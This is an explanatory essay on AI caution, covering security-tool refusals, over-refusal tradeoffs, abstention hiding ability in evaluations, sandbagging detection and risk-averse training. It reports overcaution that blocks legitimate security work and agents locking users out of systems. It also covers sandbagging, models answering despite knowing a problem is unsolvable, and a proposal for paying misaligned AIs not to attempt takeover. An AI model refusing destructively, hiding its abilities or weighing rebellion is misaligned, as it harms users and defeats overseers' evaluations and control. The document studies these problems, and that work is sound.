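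Cisco Talos says that the switch delayed the response, and argues that caution in a defensive tool often favours the attacker, who can choose a model with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face drew a milder conclusion, recommending having a capable model ready on one's own machines, partly to keep stolen credentials private. It says its experience isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It also finished the analysis in hours, when such work would usually take days, so the harm from the refusals was probably much smaller than the benefit of having AI at all.

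InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes other cybersecurity professionals who complained that the same request got a full answer, a partial one or a refusal on different days, even after a provider had verified them. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, said refusals matter because it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. The report gives no counts of these cases. Random sampling, an updated filter or a different model behind the same product could explain the changes.

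Developers have responded by checking who is asking. Anthropic's filters for its Opus and Sonnet models blocked two kinds of security request. Applicants couldn't get the restriction lifted for work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, but verified professionals could apply for access to do dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access, and Anthropic notes that ordinary secure software development doesn't require it. A similar programme covers the life sciences. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, with strong filters on Fable for the public and access to Mythos by application.

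OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a customer guide from the technology company WWT, recommends applying to both programmes for tasks such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works. InternetUA reports that OpenAI requires further approval for riskier work, such as developing exploits under controlled conditions.

Verification can improve decisions even if the filter gets no better at classifying requests, because it adds information that the text doesn't contain. It is less helpful to people without an employer to vouch for them, or to anyone who doesn't think of applying until an attack is under way. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are pushing security vendors towards models they host themselves. If so, strict filters also have a hidden drawback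 for the developer, which can no longer see how those customers use AI.

### When is over-refusal worth accepting?

For a few subjects, the case for blocking harmless requests is strong. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) points out that any doctor could explain how to poison someone without leaving a trace, but that murderous doctors are rare because medical training also instils a moral code. An AI adviser gives people the ability without that training. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. Wrongly blocking even thousands of biology questions may be reasonable when missing one dangerous request could contribute to a catastrophe.

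Blocking harmless requests has less of a downside in Anthropic's system because a blocked user still gets an answer from a weaker model, and because the realistic alternative was to hold back Fable for everyone. Anthropic estimates that holding it back would have delayed its general release by weeks or months. The argument for blocking is weaker when other models can provide the same help, since blocking a harmless request then burdens the user just as much but prevents less harm.

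Refusing can also do damage. hadad (2026), in *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, objects to agents that go beyond declining a task and act against the user. In one reported case, an AI locked someone out of their company's system for more than 24 hours. If an agent locked a hospital out of its medical records after a false alarm, it could endanger patients. Attackers could also trigger a lockout by planting a file that makes an innocent user look malicious. WWT reports that some attackers already put material in their malware to make defenders' models refuse to analyse it.

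hadad's recommendation is modest: the agent should stop, tell the user, and leave any further action to the provider. This is sensible, although an agent that stopped halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable. In such cases the safest response to a late doubt may be to finish the current step or restore the original state before stopping.

### Ambiguity aversion or a low threshold?

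Almost all of these refusals have simpler explanations than ambiguity aversion. The chatbots that took the "bat" in "softball bat" for an animal had misread the question. Anthropic said it made its biology filter broad because of the harm misuse could do. If allowing a harmful request is much worse than refusing a harmless one, a low threshold for refusal can be best even for someone who doesn't mind unknown odds. Anthropic began with a wide margin and narrowed it later, which is consistent with ambiguity aversion but also with neutrality about ambiguity, because a better classifier lowers the expected harm of letting a request through. In either case, the attitude would belong to the people who set the threshold, not to Fable.

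Verified access doesn't help distinguish between the explanations either. Confirming that someone works in security reduces uncertainty about the odds that they are a criminal, but it also lowers those odds, which is reason enough to answer.

Researchers could distinguish ambiguity aversion from a low refusal threshold by comparing a known chance of harm with an uncertain one that has the same average. Suppose a model's instructions state that exactly 1% of requests from one group of customers are malicious. For a new group, the best estimate is also 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. Researchers would send the same requests from both groups, using many seeds and wordings because refusals are so unstable, and then raise the known group's rate until the model refused both groups equally often. If the refusal rates already matched at 1%, the model would be neutral about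 ambiguity, however often it refused. If they matched only at 2%, the model would be treating the uncertain rate like a known rate of 2%, which no change of threshold could explain.

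## Does caution hide what a model can do?

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and use the results to choose safeguards. Many of these tests count correct answers, so declining a question scores the same as getting it wrong. A cautious model can therefore score below its ability, either by refusing on safety grounds or by abstaining on questions it could have answered.

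### Adding an "Unknown" option

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) call unnecessary abstention of this kind "abstention inflation" in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. In the 2026 version of their study, they gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems, each with a list of facts and a conclusion to judge true or false. Half came from FLD, a set of computer-generated problems, such as whether a greenbottle is a thirstiness, and half came from FOLIO, which uses more natural language. They then gave the models the same problems with a third option, "Unknown" or "Uncertain", which was never correct.

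| Model | FLD accuracy, before → after | FLD abstentions | FOLIO accuracy, before → after | FOLIO abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% → 53.0% | 42.4% | 87.0% → 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% → 23.2% | 69.4% | 84.2% → 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% → 54.1% | 38.6% | 88.0% → 79.2% | 15.4% |

On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points and the models abstained on 34.5% of the problems. (A partner company hosted the models, and Ling and colleagues warn that they performed very differently from the public versions.) The same change lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects. Relabelling the logic answers A, B and C made little difference, so the multiple-choice layout doesn't explain the contrast.

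Replacing "Unknown" with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed abstention by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that an extra option can trigger abstention whatever it is called. However, they still asked the models whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined, so the random word was the only option left for "undetermined". A stricter control would also have left "undetermined" out of the instructions.

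In a logic problem, unlike a question about anatomy, "Unknown" is also a claim that the facts don't settle the matter, and a model that can't find a long proof may reasonably conclude that no proof exists. Removing this third option gives the model a useful hint, because the conclusion must then be either true or false. Abstention did rise with proof length, though it could exceed 20% even on problems needing only one to three steps. On a separate set of problems where "Unknown" was the right answer, the models chose it 85.1% of the time, so they weren't choosing it blindly.

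### How much ability the abstentions hid

Ling and colleagues went back to the problems on which the models had abstained and made them choose between true and false. They got about 66% right, when guessing would give 50%. If a model knows a share α of the answers and guesses the rest, then

0.66 = α + (1 − α)/2,

which makes α about 0.32. By this estimate, roughly a third of the abstentions hid an answer that the model could work out.

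That is probably too high, because the rerun not only removed the option but also showed the model its earlier answer and told it to pay more attention and to overcome its "subjective ability limits". The original runs suggest a lower figure. If adding the option did not change accuracy on the problems the models still answered, the whole 19.8-point drop came from the 34.5% on which they abstained. They must then have got 19.8/34.5, or about 57%, of those problems right without the option. That puts α at about 0.15, so roughly three-quarters of the lost accuracy had come from lucky guesses. The extra option hid some ability, but it mostly replaced guesses with abstentions.

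The models' own explanations did not help tell the two apart. When asked whether a problem had been too difficult or was objectively unanswerable, they chose "unanswerable" for 94.6% to 100% of these abstentions, and they were wrong each time they did. This is less surprising given that "Unknown" meant the facts were insufficient, so a model that had just given that answer would have had to contradict itself to blame its own ability.

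### Instruction tuning or reward tuning?

Ling and colleagues looked for the source of the habit by comparing three versions of Olmo 3 7B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, and a version made by applying reward training directly to the base model. A language model processes text through a series of layers and normally predicts the next word from the output of the last one. They used a method called the logit lens, which applies that prediction step to the output of each earlier layer. This gives a rough idea of the answer the model would produce if it stopped there.

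At each layer, they measured

log P(unknown) − log[P(proved) + P(disproved)],

and then recorded how much it rose when "unknown" became a permitted answer. The rise came mostly in the last eight of the 33 layers. Averaged over those layers, it was 13.9 for the instruction-tuned model, 4.7 for the base model and 0.63 for the reward-trained one. In terms of odds, permitting "unknown" made it about a million times more likely relative to the other answers in the first case, 110 times in the second, and less than twice in the third.

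These results point to instruction tuning more than to reinforcement learning, but they exaggerate the difference. A model that follows instructions well gives "unknown" almost no probability when the prompt doesn't allow it, so the odds of "unknown" have more room to rise when the prompt does. The reward-trained model also had no instruction tuning, so the comparison can't show how rewards affect a model that has already been instruction-tuned. Commercial training usually applies the two in that order.

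Comparing how often base and tuned models abstain avoids the first problem. In the two smaller Gemma 4 models, tuning added 0.8 to 1.5 points of unnecessary abstention for every point of accuracy it gained on FLD. This side effect mostly disappeared in the two larger models. Ling and colleagues suggest that training examples don't distinguish between abstaining because a question has no answer and abstaining because it is hard, so a model learns that either is acceptable.

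### A signal that tracks familiarity

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found part of the mechanism behind "I don't know" answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's older models. They built a simplified copy of the model from components called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They then traced which features led to a given answer and checked the result by strengthening or weakening those features in the real model.

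When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a record of him. The reply came from a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in conversations. When the user asked about Michael Jordan instead, features associated with known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". Artificially strengthening the known-answer features for the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport.

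But a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer features. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the study, it said it couldn't confidently name one. *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that models' internal states reflect patterns of recall, not whether an answer is true.

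A default like this could cause trouble when a question is unfamiliar but answerable. Suppose a tester replaces the names of real pathogens with invented ones, to avoid publishing anything dangerous, and supplies all the facts needed to solve the problem. A model might be able to do the reasoning but abstain because it doesn't recognise the names. Nobody has shown that this happens. The models in Ling and colleagues' study did abstain more on FLD, which uses strange vocabulary, than on FOLIO, but the FLD proofs were also longer.

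The mechanism is also only a partial explanation. Activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Answering when no answer is warranted

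Models also make the opposite mistake of answering when they shouldn't. For example, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" can't be answered without the dog's weight. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 questions that models shouldn't answer outright, because of missing details, false premises or other problems. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from, and found that reasoning training reduced warranted abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway.

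Those two models learned to reason by imitating another model's reasoning, so they don't isolate the effect of rewards. The successive versions of Tülu 3 are more informative. Instruction tuning and preference training mostly increased warranted abstention, except on questions with missing context, where it fell sharply during instruction tuning. Training with an automatic checker then reduced abstention. These results broadly agree with the Olmo comparison, in which the instruction-tuned model moved furthest towards "unknown" and the reward-trained one barely moved.

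The pattern has persisted in newer models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models from six families. The models were worse at abstaining than at answering, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing, while the corresponding chat models tended to be better at abstaining. People also recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than the reasoning models did, but their task was easier because they only had to click "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable". The models' reasoning often identified the missing information within about the first quarter of the text, then continued anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain.

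### Overconfidence after reward tuning

Reward tuning can also make a model too sure of its answers. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that instruction tuning and RLHF both harm calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Ma, Wen and colleagues found that training Qwen3 8B with an automatic checker raised its average confidence on competition mathematics from about 88% to more than 98%. Its accuracy also improved, but a measure of its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

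A checker that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't reward a model for being honest about its chances. More reward tuning doesn't necessarily bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy, but supervised training can. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers gave a reward-tuned Qwen model supervised training on correct answers, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell to 3.4 percentage points. Further reinforcement learning on the same data left the gap at 13.5 points, and DPO produced a similar pattern.

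Overconfident probabilities can still be useful for ranking answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o's probabilities were far too extreme. They corrected the probabilities by dividing their logarithms by 4.1 and rescaling, which turns a confidence of 98% into about 72% when there are two options. Both before and after this correction, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time. A model's written statements of confidence are less reliable. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a test on one narrow task, stated confidence didn't usefully predict whether answers were correct for five of six frontier models.

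### The effect on a test score

Kumaran and colleagues also measured how much a cautious prompt can lower a score. GPT-4o got 63.7% of 1,000 four-option factual questions right when it had to choose an answer. The researchers then added an option to abstain, warned that some questions might have no correct answer (every question had one), and told the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry". It then got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. If it was about as accurate as before on the questions it still answered, it could have got around 60% of the questions it skipped right.

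In Ling and colleagues' study, adding an extra option hardly affected answers to multiple-choice questions, so the warning and the questions' difficulty probably mattered more than the option. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. A risk-neutral agent would use the same threshold if the penalty for a wrong answer were 3.3 times the reward for a right one, so ambiguity aversion isn't needed to explain the caution.

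In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues strengthened or weakened a pattern of internal activity associated with confidence in Gemma 3 27B. From the least to the most confident setting, the model's abstention rate fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. The answers it gave became slightly less accurate, but it answered so many more questions that the share of all questions it got right rose from about 20% to 50%. Someone who saw only those two scores might have thought they came from different models, one much more knowledgeable than the other.

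Reward tuning can conceal ability even more completely. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, giving it 1 point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model was right about 70% of the time at the start, so answering scored better on average than abstaining if the penalty was below 2.34 points. The model kept answering nearly everything when the penalty was a quarter of that size, but when it was four times that size, the model eventually abstained on at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had solved in eight out of eight attempts before training. Before it almost completely stopped answering, its accuracy on the problems it did answer had risen to between 77% and 80%. On a test that counted right answers, the model would have appeared to lose nearly all its mathematical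 ability.

The drop in firm investment forecasts after alignment tuning may have been a milder case of the same thing. Hidden ability is a safety risk because it can come back if a user rewords the question, forbids "I don't know", or retrains a model with public weights. A developer who relied on the cautious score would then have chosen safeguards for a weaker model.

### Telling caution from inability and sandbagging

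A model can also score low on purpose, which is called sandbagging, for example because its developer trained it to hide a dangerous skill. Testers can distinguish the three explanations better by changing the test than by studying a single score.

| Change to the test | If the model is cautious | If it lacks the ability | If it is sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the option to abstain | Scores well above chance on the questions it had skipped | Scores near chance | Scores near or below chance |
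| Repeat the forced question | Mostly gives the right answer | Gives varied answers, or repeats a mistake | May keep avoiding the right answer |
| Lower the penalty for mistakes | Answers more, often correctly | Answers more, mostly incorrectly | May not respond to the penalty |

The first change is the simplest. With *k* options, if a model gets a fraction *P* of the skipped questions right, the share it actually knows is about

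(*kP* − 1)/(*k* − 1).

For GPT-4o, a score of 60% on four-option questions would mean that it got about 47% of the answers right without guessing. This assumes that a guess is equally likely to land on any option. In one of Kumaran and colleagues' questions, the options for the winner of an engineering award included "Golden Gate", which can be ruled out without knowing the answer, so a guess has a one in three chance of being right.

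Testers should remove the option to answer "I don't know" in a fresh conversation, without urging the model to try harder, so that any improvement comes from the missing option alone. One of the prompts in *I-CALM* (2026) instead asks for a best guess whenever the model answers "I don't know". This is efficient, but the model's first answer may influence its guess.

Repeating the original question isn't enough to rule out unnecessary abstention. In Ling and colleagues' study, the models abstained on all three repeats for 66.1% of the problems on which they had first abstained. Rewording can reveal more, just as a different prompt recovers some of the variety that tuned models seem to have lost. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 to abstain when its confidence was below a required level, and with their first wording, changing that level hardly affected its behavior. They tried 20 paraphrases,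 and with 13 of them the model abstained more than 80% of the time when the required confidence was 100%.

To use penalties as a check, testers should tell the model the scoring rule in advance. *I-CALM* offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. A model with a probability *p* of being right should answer when

*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0.4,

or when *p* is above 70%. If the testers then offer nothing for abstaining and remove the penalty, it should always answer. A cautious model with hidden knowledge would gain many right answers from the change, while a model without the knowledge would mostly add mistakes.

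Sandbagging is the hardest of the three to detect. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that psychologists use to catch people faking memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right. A score of 10 is so unlikely by chance that the person must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. But when small language models were told to underperform, they favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, and this can produce a score close to chance.

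Shuffling the options can expose that habit. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) used this approach on Llama 3 8B, but warns that a sophisticated model could imitate the accuracy and spread of answers of a model that lacked the ability. A position habit also doesn't prove sandbagging, since Olmo 3 Instruct showed one in the urn test without being asked to underperform.

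More access to a model doesn't guarantee that auditors can tell whether it is hiding abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which were secretly underperforming, and another team tried to identify them. Even when the second team could train the models to draw out hidden abilities, it misclassified three of the five, which is worse than chance.

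## Can models be trained to a chosen degree of caution?

Much of the caution described so far was a by-product. When Ouyang and colleagues trained Mistral on examples of good behaviour, it invested less of its $10, but nobody had decided how much less. Other researchers train for caution on purpose and try to control the amount. Some teach a model to avoid its own worst answers, and others try to give it a particular attitude to gambles over money.

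### Training against the worst answers

Ordinary reward tuning maximizes the average score, so many good answers can make up for a terrible one. Risk-averse RLHF, which Sapana Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces that average with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score over the worst fraction *q* of cases.

Suppose a model can answer a medical question in two styles. A detailed answer scores 10 in 90% of cases and −20 in the other 10%, when it contains a dangerous mistake. A plain answer always scores 6. Ordinary reward tuning favours the detailed style, which averages 7. But the worst fifth of detailed answers averages −5, because half of them score −20 and half score 10. Training with *q* at 20%, which counts only the worst fifth, therefore favours the plain style, which still averages 6.

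The same quantity can be written as

max over *t* of [*t* − (average shortfall below *t*)/*q*],

where *t* is a threshold and answers that score above it have no shortfall. For the detailed style the best threshold is 10. One answer in ten falls short of it by 30, so the average shortfall is 3 and the CVaR is 10 − 3/*q* (for any *q* of at least 10%). The plain style is therefore better whenever *q* is below 75%. A smaller *q* means more caution, and *q* at 100% gives back the ordinary average.

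### A risk level that the user can set

A model trained this way has one fixed value of *q*, but a medical adviser and a story-writing tool may need different values. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes *q* as a setting at run time. During training, they paired each prompt with a randomly chosen *q*. One small network predicts the threshold *t*, and another turns *q* into weights for mixing five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, which relate the words in a text to one another.

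The main experiments used Pythia 70M, a tiny model by current standards. One task was to avoid harmful responses, and another was to complete film reviews as positively as possible. Automatic scorers rated the results, and higher scores were better. Liu and colleagues trained on five values of *q* and tested on values in between.

| Version of Pythia 70M | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
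|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Risk level stated in the prompt only | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Trained with *q* fixed at 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained with *q* fixed at 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable *q* | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Separate model for each *q* | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

The adjustable model did almost as well as a separate model for each risk level. It needed about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time than a single fixed model. Stating the risk level in the prompt of an untrained model worked much worse.

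On the safety task, though, the adjustable setting made little difference. The model with *q* fixed at 10% scored nearly as well on the worst 80% of answers as models with any other setting, so a developer could have used the most cautious version without adjusting it. The film review task showed more of a trade-off, but scores varied by about 0.2 between training runs, more than most of the gaps between the trained models.

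The theory also suggests that the setting would make no difference to a perfectly trained model. Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to the reward minus the penalty for drift, separately for each prompt. In a perfectly trained model, a better answer earns more reward, but the model has also raised its probability more, so the larger penalty exactly cancels the extra reward. Every answer therefore has the same net score, and the worst 10% do as well as the average. No other model can do better at any *q*, because the worst answers never score above the average and this model already has the highest average possible. The differences in the table must therefore come from imperfect training.

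CVaR training of this kind accounts only for how scores vary among answers to the same prompt, so it does not address advice that raters like but that turns out badly. Liu and colleagues did not have human raters check the results, and they do not settle how a developer should choose *q*. They warn that someone could use the setting to make a model less careful, and they recommend restricting it in fields such as medicine and law.

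### Paying a misaligned AI not to rebel

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose using risk aversion to reduce the danger of a takeover by misaligned AIs, meaning future AIs that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Such an AI might have little to lose by trying to take over. Paying it to cooperate would give it something to lose, but a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over would want more than half of the universe's resources.

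Thornley and MacAskill therefore suggest training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before. They recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), under which the value of having wealth *w* is

u(*w*) = 1 − exp(−α*w*).

The coefficient α sets how strong the aversion is. The AI's utility never reaches 1, however rich it becomes, so even the whole universe is worth only slightly more to it than a moderate sum. Because its attitude to gambles doesn't change with its wealth, a trainer can reward the right choice without knowing what the AI owns or expects to receive.

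In their main example α is 0.01 per dollar. The AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning unlimited resources and otherwise leaves it with nothing. It also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it *x* dollars. Rebelling is worth 0.50, so the AI cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01*x*)) > 0.50,

which holds when *x* is above 100 × log 51, or about $393. An offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future income by 10% a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying far more, in case they have misjudged the AI's attitude or its trust, and because AIs may turn out to have interests that matter morally.

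Small payments could also discourage sandbagging. Suppose doing a piece of safety research honestly would lower the AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would require almost 2% of the universe in return, while the AI in the example would accept $1.99.

More aversion isn't always safer. Suppose the AI can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With α at 0.01, stealing is worth 0.09 and cooperating is worth 0.50. With α at 0.1, the AI values $10 so highly that stealing is worth 0.63 and cooperating 0.51. The AI starts to prefer stealing when α reaches about 0.07. Above that level, a larger wage wouldn't make it cooperate, because $394 is already worth nearly as much to it as any sum could be, so it would have to become more confident of being paid.

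A developer could also aim for a much lower α. At 0.000001, the AI would be almost risk neutral about $1,000 gambles, and the necessary offer would be about $3.94 million. Forethought argues that this could still be a bargain for a superintelligent system's work, which leaves plenty of room for error in training.

### Objections to the proposal

Payment won't stop an AI that is confident enough of winning. If it puts its chance of a successful rebellion at 60% and its chance of being paid at 51%, no wage is large enough. Forethought concedes this but expects less powerful AIs to come first, perhaps as earlier stages of the same training run. Those AIs would have reason to doubt any apparent opportunity to rebel, since it might be a test. Developers could pay them to reveal their real goals and to help align their successors. The proposal would then give developers time, and its value would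 depend on how well they used it.

Some critics worry that making AIs cautious could mean losing early warnings. A bolder AI might attempt a takeover while it was still weak, and the failure would alert everyone, whereas a cautious AI might do nothing until it was strong enough to win. Thornley has replied that an AI would attempt a takeover only if it had a real chance of success, perhaps more than 1%, and that people could dismiss a failed attempt as a malfunction. A tester could get evidence from a risk-averse AI without risking a successful takeover, for example by giving it money with instructions to donate it to a particular charity and seeing whether it spent the money on something else. That evidence would probably alarm fewer people than a failed takeover.

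Thornley and MacAskill point out that if developers can buy an AI's cooperation for $394, outsiders can't outbid them just by offering more money. An AI that thinks its developer has a 51% chance of paying and a stranger has a 50% chance would turn down even the universe from the stranger. But if the AI put the stranger's chance at 52%, the stranger's offer of $396 would beat anything the developer could promise. The argument therefore depends on developers being more trustworthy than their rivals. To build that trust, Forethought suggests public commitments, legal arrangements and a long record of actual payments.

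A risk-averse AI might also refuse useful instructions that slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe. If it cared only about human welfare, it might take drastic action to prevent a tiny chance of something worse. Thornley and MacAskill advise against combining CARA with a goal of maximising welfare without limits. They think CARA fits better with following instructions and respecting rules, where disobedience would count as a catastrophe.

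An AI with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) can consistently prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of any prize, however large. The preference looks foolish, so a clever AI might reason its way out of it, but nobody could exploit it through a series of trades. Facing the same gamble many times also gives the AI no reason to change its mind, because if it dislikes each of several independent gambles, it dislikes the whole set.

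An ambiguity-averse AI would not necessarily be timid at work, because the aversion is supposed to apply only to its own resources. Employers already use bonuses to get cautious traders to take risks with a fund's money. Whether training can limit the aversion in this way is an empirical question, as is the larger question of whether an attitude learned from small gambles would hold when the AI stood to gain control of the world.

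### From small prizes to enormous ones

Current models are far from the target. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how far below its average payoff a model values a gamble. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash discounted gambles by about 5% at the lowest stakes and 15% at $10 million, while GPT-5.6 Sol's discount rose from zero at $10 to about 8% at $10 million. With α at 0.01, an AI would value a coin toss that pays $20 million or nothing at $69, a discount of almost 100%. Because the models' discounts changed with the stakes, a test with small sums can't show how they would behave with large ones.

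Wang and colleagues trained models towards several chosen attitudes to risk. They found that the effect of training lasted on new gambles, whereas the effect of instructions in the prompt mostly didn't. DPO worked better than supervised training on example answers.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, tested whether risk aversion generalizes across the jump in scale that the proposal depends on. (This is a different Zhang from the one who led *Verbalized Sampling*.) They trained models on gambles with prizes up to $100, then offered them prizes worth vastly more than the world economy. Each of the largest gambles included a toy version of cooperating for a likely but modest payment and a toy version of rebelling for a less likely but enormous one.

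Before training, Qwen3 8B cooperated in about 2% of these cases. Supervised training on example answers raised this to 70%, and DPO raised it to 52%. Adding a pattern of internal activity associated with risk aversion raised it to 39% without further training. Supervised training did better than DPO here, but Wang and colleagues found the reverse, so neither method is reliably better for this purpose.

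The jump to 70% is impressive, but Zhang and colleagues say it isn't enough for a dependable safeguard. If each choice were independent, a model that cooperated 70% of the time would have less than a 3% chance of cooperating at all of ten opportunities to rebel. The example answers also worked through the CARA calculation explicitly. Applying a learned formula to larger numbers may be easier than keeping a preference when a real opportunity arises and nobody has set out the options and their odds.

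### Training a character

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tried describing a cautious character instead of showing the model examples of solved gambles. The description includes lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and gives the CARA formula with α = 0.01.

One copy of the model has this description in its prompt and acts as the teacher. Another copy, without the description, answers 960 open-ended questions about matters such as careers, budgets and research plans. None of these questions is a choice between gambles with numerical odds. Training then makes the second copy's word choices more like the teacher's.

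Dhoot and colleagues tried 12 versions of the description on each of four models. As baselines, they trained the same models with Zhang and colleagues' methods. They tested all the trained models on the original menus and on four changed formats. In the changed formats, the choice was part of a larger task, required a tool call, came with odds stated in words, or involved dividing a budget. The table shows how often the best character-trained version made the choice CARA recommends.

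| Model | Original menus, before → after | Changed formats, before → after | Baselines on changed formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 44% → 54% | 55% → 90% | 52% to 57% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 19% → 39% | 28% → 95% | 46% to 50% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10% → 86% | 47% → 77% | 46% to 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% → 91% | 53% → 75% | 51% to 83% |

Character training clearly beat the baselines on the changed formats for the Qwen models, but the best baseline did better for both Gemma models. The comparison slightly favours character training because Dhoot and colleagues used the best of 12 character-trained versions but ran each baseline only once. They chose that version before testing the changed formats, so the results of those tests didn't influence the choice.

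Strangely, the Qwen models did much better on the unfamiliar formats than on the original menus. This may be because the original test told models to think briefly and return only the label of their choice, while the unfamiliar formats didn't. When dividing a budget, the two trained Qwen models typically wrote 2,500 to 3,900 tokens before answering. They may have learned to do the calculation more than they learned the preference. If so, demanding a quick answer would remove much of their caution.

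The larger Gemma model seems to have learned a cruder habit of favoring the safer option. On the budget questions, it put nothing into the gamble every time, and its typical answer was two tokens long. In a separate calibration test, it turned down all 64 gambles, although CARA recommends taking them. Always taking the safer option would also have produced its perfect scores on the other three changed formats. But on Zhang and colleagues' test for excessive caution, it still took 62% of the good gambles, down from 82% before training. The smaller Gemma model took 59% of the gambles in the calibration test, while the Qwen models took nearly all of them.

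The caution also spread unevenly to other people's money, although under the description the model should follow the user's preferences there. The best version of the smaller Gemma made the CARA choice with a user's money 57% of the time, up from 23%. The larger one barely changed, at 26%. Dhoot and colleagues count this as weak transfer, but the larger model's result is arguably better for Thornley and MacAskill's purposes, since they want a model to be cautious only about its own resources.

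Training had one consistent side effect, a stronger preference for immediate reward. Averaged over the 12 descriptions, the share of answers favouring a sooner reward rose from 55% to 68% in the smaller Qwen, from 33% to 72% in the larger Qwen, from 25% to 43% in the smaller Gemma and from 7% to 26% in the larger Gemma. Some of this came from the training method, because the larger Qwen's share also rose, to 53%, when Dhoot and colleagues trained it to be an unrelated character, the keeper of a small-town mineral collection. Training the Gemma models to be the same character had little effect, so their increases probably came from the cautious character.

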